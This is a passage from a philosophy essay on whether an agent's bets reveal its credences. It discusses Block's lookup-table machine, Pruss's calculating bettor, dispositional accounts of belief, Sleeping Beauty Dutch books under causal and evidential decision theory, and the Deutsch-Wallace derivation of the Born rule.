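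Block estimates the number of possible conversations. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure Block calls arbitrary, and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, then there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In a smaller version, the programmers store just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, this version still contains 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

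Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But the machine differs from a two-way radio, which produces clever remarks only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers finish their work before the conversation begins, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, a view he calls psychologism. Martians with mental mechanisms very different from ours could still be intelligent, because psychologism only has to exclude some ways of producing the behaviour, such as searching a list. The machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident. Block admits that he can't say exactly what richness the machine's processing lacks, but he compares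 his position to that of someone who rejects a definition of life because it implies that paper clips are alive, even though they have no better definition to offer.

Block extends the example from conversation to action. Sense organs with limited resolution can receive only finitely many sequences of signals in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each sequence. A robot built this way would take an umbrella when clouds gathered and pay £0.80 for a bet on rain. If Block is right, the robot has no credence in rain and no desire to seem to have one.

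The robot could also fit a representation theorem at least as well as a person does. The programmers can leave out the choices that break Savage's conditions, such as those many people make in Allais's problem. A finite table can't rank every act in Savage's theory, but people don't do that either. So if the theorem's numbers describe an agent's credences whenever its choices fit, the robot has a better claim to credences than we do. If the robot has no credences, then fitting the theorem isn't enough to have them.

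### Bets that come from a calculation

People can also make bets that aren't based on their own confidence. Pruss (2021), in *Credences and decision-theoretic behavior*, considers the proposition that exactly two of the last six coin tosses in the world landed heads. Of the 64 possible sequences, 15 have exactly two heads, so the probability is 15/64, or about 0.23. Suppose an agent writes down the formula for this number but doesn't work it out, and wrongly guesses that it is about three quarters. He is fairly confident that there were exactly two heads, and will say so if anyone asks.

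When someone offers him a bet, though, he calculates. For a prize of $19 he multiplies 19 by the top of the formula, divides by the bottom and gets $4.45. He never compares the result with his opinion. His bets fit a credence of about a quarter, but Pruss thinks his real credence is about three quarters. Pruss sees a continuum from doing the sum in one's head, on paper or with a calculator to asking a computer in plain English what the bet is worth. The computer's answers needn't reflect the agent's credence, so Pruss thinks the agent's own sums needn't either. One commenter suggested that the implicit credence of someone who relies on the computer is "whatever the computer says". That describes how the agent bets, but he could bet that way with no idea whether the computer's number was high or low.

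A behaviourist can point out that this agent doesn't behave in every way like someone with a credence of 15/64. The agent says that two heads are likely, and would probably pay far more for the bet if he had no time to calculate. So the example refutes the view that an agent's considered bets fix his credences, which the betting definition needs, but not a behaviourism that counts everything he says and does. His bets are also exactly the rational ones, although his confidence is a mistake, so we can't infer from the rationality of his bets that his credence is rational.

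### Whether an impossible machine matters

Nobody could build a machine that stored 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) uses this kind of argument to defend the Turing test, and refers to a longer paper called "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". If that claim is right, sensible conversation is good evidence of thought, because whatever produces it must be doing more than repeating what it has stored. Behaviour could then be evidence of thought, or a measure of it, but still not its definition, because Block's counterexample, like the super-spartans, only has to be logically possible.

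One could still doubt whether our concept of thought, which we learned among people and animals, applies reliably to anything so unlike them. Block replies that we already accept, in applying the ordinary concept, that performance can mislead. In his example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each one's moves against the other. When we find out, we stop thinking he is a genius. But Jones would be lost against a single opponent, so he lacks a master's dispositions, and a behaviourist can explain why we change our minds without mentioning inner processes. The story shows that observed behaviour can mislead us, but not that a complete set of dispositions could.

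Another response is to define intelligence so that a machine of impossible size doesn't qualify. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Block that he would define it as the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources required. This excludes the list, but Block points out that it also abandons behaviourism, because it depends on what happens inside the machine. Block also imagines a computer that imitates someone by calculating the movements of every particle in her body. He doubts that this computer would think, even though it might avoid the explosion, but he admits that his argument is incomplete. The case is much less clear than that of the list, because the computer's processing is complex.

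### The pattern in behaviour

Dennett's theory of belief makes it easier for the machine to count as having beliefs. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that he counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. We can settle this without asking whether it "really" has beliefs. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that such predictions succeed because the agent's behaviour has a real pattern, which we discern when we interpret the agent as acting on beliefs and desires. He compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which some of his critics consider obviously useful fictions and others consider obviously real.

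By this standard Block's robot has beliefs, since we can predict that it will take an umbrella by supposing that it expects rain and wants to stay dry. Schwitzgebel similarly concludes, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, that on views like Dennett's a thing made of solid balsa wood would think plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted outwardly like someone who thinks so.

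Someone who accepts this can keep behaviourism about whole systems of belief and desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a behaviourist who defines mental states all together and refuses to add any requirement about the processes inside. This position is consistent, but it is hard to combine with Dennett's condition about search, and it has trouble with a Clara who has no price. The simplest way to predict her behaviour is to suppose that she is confident of rain and has ordinary desires, so the behaviourist would credit her with an opinion she knows she doesn't hold.

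### Dispositions to think and to feel

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, agrees with Ryle that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, but treats dispositions to think and feel as central. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there if she wants one. She is also disposed to say silently to herself that there is beer in the fridge, to feel surprised if she finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. Someone has a belief if she matches its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context.

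The dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. A man who is stingy with his beer may tell a thirsty guest that he has none while fully believing that he has some. His stinginess explains the lie, so the lie doesn't count against his having the belief. Clara's wish to seem confident explains her umbrella and her bets in the same way, so they are no reason to deny that she expects a dry day.

Pruss's agent may be a less clear case. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana but is suspicious and afraid when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. In his view, once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes. A middling credence such as 0.6 would misdescribe her, because she is confident of opposite things in different situations. If relying on a calculation excuses the betting of Pruss's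 agent, his credence is about three quarters, as Pruss says, rather than 15/64. If it doesn't, he may be an in-between case like Geraldine, and 15/64 would not fully describe him either.

Schwitzgebel, like Block, denies that Block's robot fully believes, but for a different reason. He thinks that something with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer, and he suggests the word "belief*", with an asterisk, for what such a thing has if it behaves in the right ways. On his account, a robot that also had all the right thoughts and feelings would believe, however its insides worked. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts this "superficial" account with "deep" ones, which identify believing with whatever causes the pattern of dispositions.

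This account handles the actor well, but it abandons behaviourism, since surprise and silent speech are not behaviour. Schwitzgebel says he has no behaviourist aims and doesn't want to replace talk of belief with something else. He does claim Ryle as an early, wavering ally, because Ryle's skater shudders and imagines disasters.

The account also undermines the weaker version of the argument from acting to believing, which assumes only that credences entail certain dispositions to act. Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary for any belief. If the same is true of credences, showing that refusing a bet is irrational doesn't show that any credence is irrational.

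## Sleeping Beauty, whose bets do not settle her credence

Pruss's agent ignores his own confidence when he bets. An agent who takes her confidence into account can still bet at odds that don't match it, if she may be making the same bet twice without knowing it. The usual example comes from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

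### One half or one third

Some philosophers, called halfers, answer 1/2. That was her credence in heads on Sunday, and she knew she would wake up whatever happened, so she seems to learn nothing about the coin by waking. Others, called thirders, answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads, so her credence that this one does should be 1/3.

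Elga gives a more careful argument for 1/3. When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, since the two wakings would seem exactly alike to her. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could toss it on Monday night without changing the problem, and she should think a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet is equally likely to land heads or tails. So tails and Monday is as likely as each of the other two possibilities. Her three credences are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/3.

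David Lewis argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, because she gets no new evidence about the coin. On his view, she should split the other half between the two tails wakings, with 1/4 for each. But if she then learns that it is Monday, the usual rule for updating raises her credence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even though the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet. Some halfers avoid this by changing the rule so that her credence stays at 1/2. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams and argues, from principles Lewis's followers accept, that her credence in heads should be 1/2 during a dream but lower once she realises that the researchers have woken her.

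### Four ways to bet on the same coin

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a bookmaker offers her a bet on the coin. She loses $10 if it landed tails and wins some amount if it landed heads. She values every dollar equally and cares about her total winnings across wakings. The amount she needs to win on heads to accept the bet depends on both her credence and how she takes the other waking into account.

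In causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it would cause. Accepting the bet now doesn't cause Beauty to accept it on the other day, so she considers only the $10 at stake now.

Evidential decision theory judges an act by how things are likely to turn out given that the agent does it. If the coin lands tails, Beauty will be in the same state of mind at both wakings, so if she accepts the bet now, she will almost certainly accept it both times and lose $20.

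We can find W, the smallest amount she needs to win on heads, by setting her expected gain equal to her expected loss.

| | Credence in heads | Expected gain = expected loss | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 × W = 1/2 × $10 | $10 |
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 × W = 1/2 × $20 | $20 |
| Causal thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 × W = 2/3 × $10 | $20 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 × W = 2/3 × $20 | $40 |

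An observer who read credences off these odds would get 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/5. The observer would be wrong about both evidential agents and couldn't tell the evidential halfer from the causal thirder, who place the same bets even though the halfer's credence in heads is 1/2 and the thirder's is 1/3. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, concludes that we can't work out either Beauty's credence or her decision theory from her actions alone.

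No bet on the coin, whatever its terms, will separate the causal thirder from the evidential halfer as long as Beauty acts the same way at every waking. Suppose the bookmaker offers the bet at every waking but only Monday's bet counts. The causal thirder has a credence of 1/3 in heads and Monday and 1/3 in tails and Monday, so she needs to win $10 on heads. The evidential halfer expects to lose $10 in total if the coin landed tails, so she needs $10 too. They agree because they add up the same amounts. The halfer gives tails the same weight as heads and counts everything she would win or lose over both tails wakings. The thirder gives each tails waking the same weight as the heads waking and counts what she would win or lose at each.

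Beauty's other choices might settle her credence. In Newcomb's problem, a box on the table contains $1,000, and a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a second, closed box only if she foresaw that the chooser would leave the first one behind. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do that nearly always get $1 million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in them. If we first saw which choice Beauty made here, we could tell which theory she follows and then work out her credence from her bets on the coin, much as we used the lawn sprinkler to work out Vera's and Otto's. A behaviourist can therefore insist that the halfer and the thirder differ in their dispositions. But we would have to assume that Beauty follows the same theory in both decisions, and the behaviourist can no longer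 say that her credence in heads is just a matter of how she bets on heads.

### Sure losses over several days

The bets in an ordinary Dutch book are all available at once, but Christopher Hitchcock used one spread over several days to argue that Beauty should be a thirder. *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, by Bradley and Leitgeb, describes a version in which she stakes £15 on tails at even odds on Sunday, and then £10 on heads at even odds each time she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. Either way, she loses £5 overall. The bookmaker sleeps, wakes and forgets along with her, because if he knew what day it was, he could profit from that knowledge and her losses wouldn't reveal any fault in her beliefs.

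But only a causal halfer will accept the bets on waking. Arntzenius (2002), in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, had already pointed out that an evidential halfer would refuse them, because she would expect to lose twice on tails. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, considers a similar bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $80 in total on tails. For an evidential halfer, its expected value is (1/2 × 60) − (1/2 × 80) = −10 dollars. Schwarz thinks Beauty shouldn't reason this way, because a rational choice depends on what an act would cause, not on whether it would be good news. Hitchcock's argument was supposed to be about what Beauty should believe, but it depends on this view about how she should decide.

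R. A. Briggs found bets that trap the evidential thirder instead. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, restates them with a small sweetener added to each bet. If we set the sweetener at $1, they are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +17 | −14 |
| Monday's bet | −19 | +6 |
| Tuesday's bet | (asleep) | +6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

On Sunday everyone agrees that the chance of heads is 1/2, so the first bet has an expected gain of $1.50. When the evidential thirder wakes, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads and expects to win $6 twice if the coin landed tails. She values the second bet at (1/3 × −19) + (2/3 × 12), or about $1.67, so she accepts it, and the two bets together leave her $2 poorer however the coin landed. The causal thirder counts only one win of $6 and values the second bet at about −$2.33, and the evidential halfer values it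 at −$3.50, so both refuse it.

If Beauty should have whichever credence protects her from such losses, she should be a thirder when she reasons causally and a halfer when she reasons evidentially. She therefore can't use this argument to decide how confident to be of heads until she has settled which way to reason. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that thirders escape Dutch books because their answer fits the standard rules for updating after all, but Briggs's bets show that fitting those rules doesn't protect a thirder who reasons evidentially.

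Kai Draper and Joel Pust complicated this division by showing that Lewis's kind of halfer can lose whichever decision theory she uses, if the bookmaker tells her on Monday what day it is. On Sunday she can stake $12 on tails at even odds. On Monday, when learning the day has raised her credence in heads to 2/3, she can risk $16 to win $8 on heads. She then loses $4 however the coin lands. Each bet is made only once, so it doesn't matter how she would count a repeated one. Halfers whose credence stays at 1/2 after they learn it is Monday avoid this loss.

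The other result, from Conitzer (2015), *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, is a variant in which evidential decision theorists face a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. It depends on treating one's choice as evidence about what one does at wakings where one's information is different but symmetrical. For example, Beauty might wake in a red room on one day and a blue room on the other, and learn nothing about the coin from the colours. If Conitzer is right, an evidential decision theorist can't always avoid a sure loss by choosing between these two credences.

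### Forged notes and imaginary bets

Bradley and Leitgeb accept that Beauty must bet at a thirder's odds to avoid Hitchcock's trap, but deny that she must have a thirder's credence. They describe two cases in which, they think, nobody would confuse betting odds with credences.

In the first, a bookmaker tosses a fair coin and then offers you an even bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, a trickster has replaced both your notes and the bookmaker's with forgeries. You know this but can't tell the forgeries from real notes. You should refuse the bet, since you can lose real money but win only forgeries. Yet the offer looks the same either way, so your credence in heads should still be 1/2.

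The case of the forged notes is a good counterexample to reading credences off odds. The forgery makes money worthless in one of the two states, and the decision theorist misread Mr Smith's bets for much the same reason. Expected utility theory already explains the refusal once we describe the prizes correctly.

The second case is closer to Beauty's. If the coin landed tails, you get two real offers of an even bet on heads, one after the other. If it landed heads, you get one real offer and hallucinate another, and you can't tell which is which. Again your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. For a stake of £10, the present offer has a 1/2 chance of being a real bet that you lose, a 1/4 chance of being a real bet that you win, and a 1/4 chance of being imaginary. Its expected value is −£5 + £2.50 = −£2.50, so you should refuse. Bradley and Leitgeb say that replacing the hallucination with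 sleep and adding the amnesia is enough to give Beauty's situation. In all three cases, they say, the agent should refuse a bet that looks fair given her credence because the size or existence of the bet depends on how the coin landed, and she can't detect the difference. Any norm connecting credences with bets should make an exception for such cases.

Moving from hallucination to sleep changes more than Bradley and Leitgeb allow. Someone who hallucinates a bet can wonder whether it is real, but if the coin lands heads, Beauty has no Tuesday waking at which to wonder anything. A halfer assigns her whole credence of 1/2 in heads to heads and Monday, so if she counts only the present bet, its expected value is zero. Bradley and Leitgeb make it negative by adding together the values of the Monday and Tuesday bets. An evidential reasoner could do that, and so could Beauty if she were planning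 on Sunday, but a halfer who reasons causally has no obvious reason to.

A thirder can also use the example to argue for 1/3. If you learned that the present offer was real, you would rule out one of four equally likely possibilities, and your credence in heads would fall to 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb challenge Hitchcock to say what Beauty knows that the victim of the hallucination doesn't. The thirder's answer is that she knows she is awake, which rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. Halfers deny that she ever had to rule this possibility out, so the example leads back to the original dispute.

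Counting accuracy instead of money doesn't resolve the problem either. Suppose Beauty wants her credence in heads to have the lowest expected squared error, the measure by which Ida's credences did badly. If her credence is x, her error is (1 − x)² on heads and x² at each waking on tails. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton showed that the best credence is 1/3 if we add up the errors at all her wakings, and 1/2 if we average them within each experiment. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, objects that adding them up rewards her for misrepresenting her opinion. Suppose an examiner tells you he will mark your forecast twice if a coin lands tails. You then have a reason to report a lower number for heads, but not to think heads less likely. A thirder will answer that Beauty has an opinion at each of two wakings, whereas the examiner is marking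 one opinion twice. So the choice between adding and averaging seems to presuppose an answer to the problem.

### Beliefs that have to pay their way

Some people reply that if bets and credences conflict, we should change the credences until they lead to the right bets. DiGiovanni calls this view pragmatism and rejects it. It concerns anthropic beliefs, which people form by treating facts about their own place in the world as evidence about what the world is like. A pragmatist thinks that a rule for forming such beliefs is reasonable if and only if we choose our actions by the beliefs it yields and those actions meet the standards of decision theory, for example by never guaranteeing a loss. Pragmatists can therefore argue from acting to believing without the behaviourist premise that credences are dispositions to bet. They need only claim that there is no other standard by which to judge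 credences.

Pragmatists also have a complaint that doesn't involve sure losses. Paul Christiano considers a calculator that answers a mathematical question correctly 99% of the time. If you started with a credence of 0.5 and the calculator displays "yes", he thinks you should clearly bet as though the chance of "yes" were 99%. But suppose that a hundred people who think exactly alike each use such a calculator, and care equally about everyone's winnings. If the answer is yes, 99 of them will see "yes", and if it is no, only one will. An evidential decision theorist who sees "yes" raises her credence to 0.99, and also reasons that 99 people, including her, will win the bet if she is right, whereas only she will lose if she is wrong. She will therefore risk up to 99 × 99 = $9,801 to win $1. Christiano objects that she counts the same evidence twice, and he would prefer that she not update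 on it.

DiGiovanni's main reply is that pragmatism makes beliefs depend on the wrong things. Someone who was a thirder because she accepted causal decision theory would have to become more confident of heads if an argument about Newcomb's boxes converted her to evidential decision theory. If she was unsure which theory to accept, her credence in heads would have to depend on how confident she was in each. It would also depend on her values. An evidential thirder who doesn't care what she wins at other wakings needs only $20 on heads, not $40, and so has no reason to become a halfer. If she started to care about her other wakings, she would have a reason to become one, although she had learned nothing about the coin. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which our beliefs should depend on our values in this way.

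DiGiovanni also denies that Briggs's bets show the evidential thirder to be irrational. If the thirder can commit on Sunday to refusing the later bets, she will, because she can already see that taking all the bets guarantees a loss. If she can't, the Sunday bet is already in place when she wakes, and she only has to decide whether to accept a further bet that she thinks favourable. A pragmatist will object that someone who commits in advance isn't really using her beliefs. DiGiovanni answers that, under decision theory, we should choose the best available act, and an act the thirder has ruled out in advance is no longer available.

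That seems right as a defence of her beliefs, but it leaves her with a practical problem. On Sunday she would pay up to $3.50 to prevent herself from accepting the later bets, and if nobody offers her the chance, she will accept them and lose money. But people who expect to be tempted also try to restrict their later choices, and we don't normally infer that the belief they will later act on must be false.

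Refusing to update can fail by the pragmatist's own standard too. DiGiovanni adapts an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which ten people wait in separate cubicles. If a fair coin lands heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose one of them sees her red jacket, refuses to treat it as evidence about the coin, and cares only about her own money. She values the bet at (1/2 × 2) − (1/2 × 1) = $0.50 and accepts. But before the toss she had a 1/20 chance of winning and a 1/2 chance of losing, so a policy of accepting was worth (1/20 × 2) − (1/2 × 1) = −$0.40. Christiano's remedy works only for people who care about everyone in their position and whose decisions match.

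### Deciding without the probability

Armstrong agrees that Beauty's values affect how she should bet, but he does without her credence on waking rather than adjusting it to suit her values. His *anthropic decision theory* selects the policy she would want to follow at every waking, given the ordinary probability of the coin, what she cares about, and the fact that she will make the same decision each time she wakes.

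Suppose that whenever she wakes, she can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total that all her wakings gain, the policy of buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3, as a causal thirder would. If she treats her wakings as separate people and cares about how well they do on average, the policy is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, and she should buy only below £1/2, as a causal halfer would. If each waking is selfish, the price depends on what selfishness means. Armstrong imagines two otherwise identical people, Beauty and Snow White. After tails the researchers wake both, and after heads only one of them, chosen at random. A Beauty who cares only about her own body should pay up to £2/3. If heads would make her care about whichever of them woke, but tails would leave her caring only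 about herself, she should pay up to £1/2.

None of these calculations uses a credence about where Beauty finds herself, and Armstrong thinks the best arguments for giving her one fail. Long-run frequencies give 1/3 if we count wakings and 1/2 if we count experiments, and Dutch books don't favour either answer until we specify how much Beauty, at each waking, cares about herself at the others. He therefore doesn't describe her as having a credence that differs from her betting odds.

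The theory is a good way to choose, and it explains why people who argue about Beauty's bets so often misunderstand each other. It is less convincing as an argument that there is nothing for Beauty to believe, because it relies on a probability of 1/2 for the coin, which the story supplies. Outside such stories, people have to form opinions before they know which policies to favour. They also ask about their place in the world out of curiosity, and may wonder whether the universe contains many others just like them without having any bet in mind.

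### Betting one way and expecting another

Carlsmith sees no need to give up either the credence or the bets. An evidential halfer can insist on winning $20 on heads for every $10 she risks, because she knows she may be betting twice, and still be as confident of seeing heads when she leaves her room as she would be after any other toss. In a remark that DiGiovanni quotes, Carlsmith is surprised that people adjust their beliefs in order to bet a certain way, "instead of just, you know, betting that way". He compares the case to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Someone who can see the million dollars, and still thinks it right to leave the $1,000 behind, should just leave it, and needn't persuade herself that she can't see into the box.

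One reader replied to Carlsmith that if evidential decision theorists would be silly to bet by a certain kind of credence, it is hard to see what that credence is for. The reader also asked what principled reasoning would lead such an agent to a credence of 1/2 if she wants to bet at a thirder's odds. On this view, it would be better to use "credence" for whatever number ought to guide the bet. Rees raises a similar possibility in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, which treats betting odds as dispositions and credences as states of mind. Since agents in Beauty's position avoid Dutch books by acting on their odds, Rees suggests that odds, rather than credences, may play the functional role in rational action, though founding decision theory on odds also causes problems.

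Carlsmith answered that the main arguments for 1/3 don't involve evidential decision theory, so we can assess them without knowing how Beauty makes decisions. A more direct reply is that the evidential halfer uses her credence to work out her odds. She multiplies it by what she stands to win or lose over all her wakings, and if it were 1/3 instead of 1/2, she would need $40 instead of $20 to accept the bet. Her odds can't replace her credence, because they also depend on the terms of the bet. When the bookmaker announces that only Monday's bet will count, the amount she needs drops from $20 to $10, though she has learned nothing about the coin. If her odds were her credence, the announcement would have made her more confident of heads.

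The rejoinder is stronger against the claim that the evidential halfer and the causal thirder disagree. They accept the same bets on the coin, and repeating the experiment won't show either to be wrong, since each is well calibrated by her own way of counting. The remaining difference is that the thirder should be more surprised than the halfer if she steps out of her room and sees heads. A strict behaviourist can't appeal to her surprise unless it shows in what she does. Anyone who takes the surprise seriously has to explain why one degree of it would be more fitting than the other, and halfers and thirders have been arguing about that since 2000.

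## The agent in a branching universe

Unlike Sleeping Beauty, who doesn't know how the coin landed, an agent who accepts Hugh Everett's reading of quantum mechanics can know in advance everything that will result from a measurement. She still has to decide how to bet on it. Some physicists and philosophers think that she should bet as if she were uncertain, and that this is enough for the results to have probabilities.

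### Every outcome on some branch

In quantum mechanics, an atom's state can combine several alternatives, such as a path up through a magnet and a path down. Each alternative has a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the alternative's weight. The weights add up to 1. In the textbook version of the theory, a measurement makes one alternative happen at random, and under the Born rule, each alternative's probability equals its weight.

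In 1957 Everett proposed dropping the random step. The measuring device and the person who reads it then become part of the combination too. On one branch she sees the device show "up", and on another she sees it show "down". Both branches are real, but they barely affect each other, so each seems to its inhabitants to be the whole world.

Suppose Edith accepts this and is about to measure an atom with a weight of 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down. She knows that one future Edith will see "up" and another will see "down", so she seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. In *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Wilson (2013) separates three problems this raises: what probability could be in such a universe, why it should equal the weight, and how experiments could support the theory.

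### Betting by weight

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to prove from assumptions that don't involve probability that a rational agent in Edith's position bets as though the weights were probabilities. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned the argument into a rigorous theorem. Some of its conditions are like Savage's, for example that preferences are transitive. Others concern physics, such as indifference between acts that produce the same physical state.

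In the simplest case, the two results have equal weight. One game pays Edith £10 if the result is up, and another pays her £10 if it is down. Price's *Probability in the Everett World* quotes a passage in which Wallace supposes that someone erases the record of the result once she has her money. Edith doesn't mind the erasure, since she cares only about the money. Afterwards, both games end in the same physical state, with a branch of weight 1/2 on which she has £10 and another of weight 1/2 on which she has nothing. So she should be indifferent between the games.

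Deutsch's reasoning then gives the price. Suppose that her utilities are her gains in pounds and that each game is worth V to her. Acting as banker in the first game, and so paying out £10 on up, is worth −V. If she also receives £10 for certain, her position is worth 10 − V. This leaves her with nothing on up and £10 on down, as in the second game, so V = 10 − V and V = 5. She will therefore pay up to £5 for either game, as would someone with a credence of 1/2 in each result.

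Price imagines a heretic who counts the down outcome twice as heavily as the up outcome even when their weights are equal. She agrees that the two games end in the same physical state but prefers the second because she thinks she has a better chance of winning it. Wallace can exclude her only by assuming that an agent should be indifferent between acts with the same physical result. This assumption is plausible for someone who thinks the physical state is all there is, but it is a substantial claim about rationality.

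Deutsch extends the result to any number of branches with equal weights, then to unequal ones. Suppose up has weight 1/3 and down has weight 2/3. The experimenter can connect a second system to the atom so that the down branch divides into two branches of weight 1/3 each. A bet that pays £9 on down then pays on two of three equal branches, so it is worth £6. If Edith doesn't care whether the experimenter takes this extra step, the bet is also worth £6 without it.

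Wallace calls this indifference to how a measurement is carried out *measurement neutrality*. An agent who thinks every branch should count equally would reject it.

| How the experimenter measures the atom | Branches with up | Branches with down | Value of £9 on down, by weight | Value of £9 on down, by counting branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | One (1/3) | One (2/3) | £6 | £4.50 |
| With the second system | One (1/3) | Two (1/3 each) | £6 | £6 |

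In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) thinks it isn't obviously unreasonable to care how many successors one has, but argues there is no such number. Branching is continuous, and slightly different ways of dividing the universe into branches can give very different counts while leaving the total weight of each result the same. This defeats branch-counting but, as she says, it doesn't prove measurement neutrality.

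Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that Deutsch's derivation contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Greaves replies that Deutsch's unstated assumptions, once Wallace had identified them, turned out not to be directly about probability. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) raises the worry that Wallace's account of how branches form may rely on the Born rule, which would make his proof circular.

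### From weights to credences

Even if the argument succeeds, it only shows how Edith should bet. Wallace compares an agent like her with someone who thinks that only one result will occur and whose credences match the objective probabilities. The two would choose the same bets, so they would be "indistinguishable in terms of their behavioural dispositions". If a credence is nothing more than such dispositions, Edith has a credence of 2/3 in down. But she is certain that both a "down" branch and an "up" branch will exist, so it is hard to say what she is two-thirds confident of.

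Deutsch avoids the question with a definition. He argues that a rational agent decides as if the Born rule were true, and takes this to be the rule's "effective meaning". Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, say that on his view quantum probabilities come from the decisions of ideally rational agents and have no independent existence. This is close to behaviourism, but it concerns the probabilities in one physical theory, not belief in general.

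Wallace believes in both objective probabilities and credences, and defines them differently. In his 2012 book, which Brown and Ben Porath quote, he defines objective probability functionally, as whatever plays a certain role in guiding a rational agent's credences. The weights would exist even if nobody ever bet, but they are probabilities because of how they figure in the actions of ideally rational agents. March reports in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?* that, for credence, the book begins with the betting definition, applied to bets that pay Edith's successors on every branch where the result occurs. Wallace treats this as a first approximation to a definition based on a representation theorem like Savage's.

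So both men need a definition that ties credence to preference, because without one they have at most a rule for betting. Brown and Ben Porath add that Wallace's argument doesn't explain why objective probabilities should guide credences. They think Wallace presupposes this and then identifies something in the physics to play the role of objective probability.

### Caring about branches

Simon Saunders, another defender of Everett, argues that Edith should feel uncertain after all. He says she can't expect to see both results at once, so she should expect to become just one of her successors, without knowing which. Greaves replies that we can be uncertain only about a fact we don't know, and that Edith knows all the relevant facts. In Greaves's view, Edith should expect to see "up" and also expect to see "down", though no single successor will see both.

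We could instead define being uncertain as giving some weight to more than one outcome when making decisions. Greaves thinks using this definition here would be viciously circular. The original worry was that decision theory applies only to people who are uncertain, so we can't answer it by applying decision theory to people and calling them uncertain on that basis.

On her own reading, the weights measure how much a rational agent cares about each branch. In her example, an agent called Edith can sign a form that will give her down successor chocolate and make her up successor eat olives, which Edith hates. If chocolate is better than nothing by as much as olives are worse, Edith signs, because she cares twice as much about her down successor as about her up successor. Someone with the same tastes who thought down twice as likely as up would also sign.

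No bet on the result can distinguish the two readings. The amount Edith will pay depends on a branch's share multiplied by the utility of what happens there, and, as with Rosa the ice-cream seller, her bets don't show whether the share belongs to her beliefs or to her values. Her speech might distinguish them. Asked whether she will see "up", Edith will answer "certainly" if she cares about both branches and "probably not" if she feels uncertain. A behaviourist who counts speech as behaviour can use this difference, but must then give up the claim that her betting prices fix her credences.

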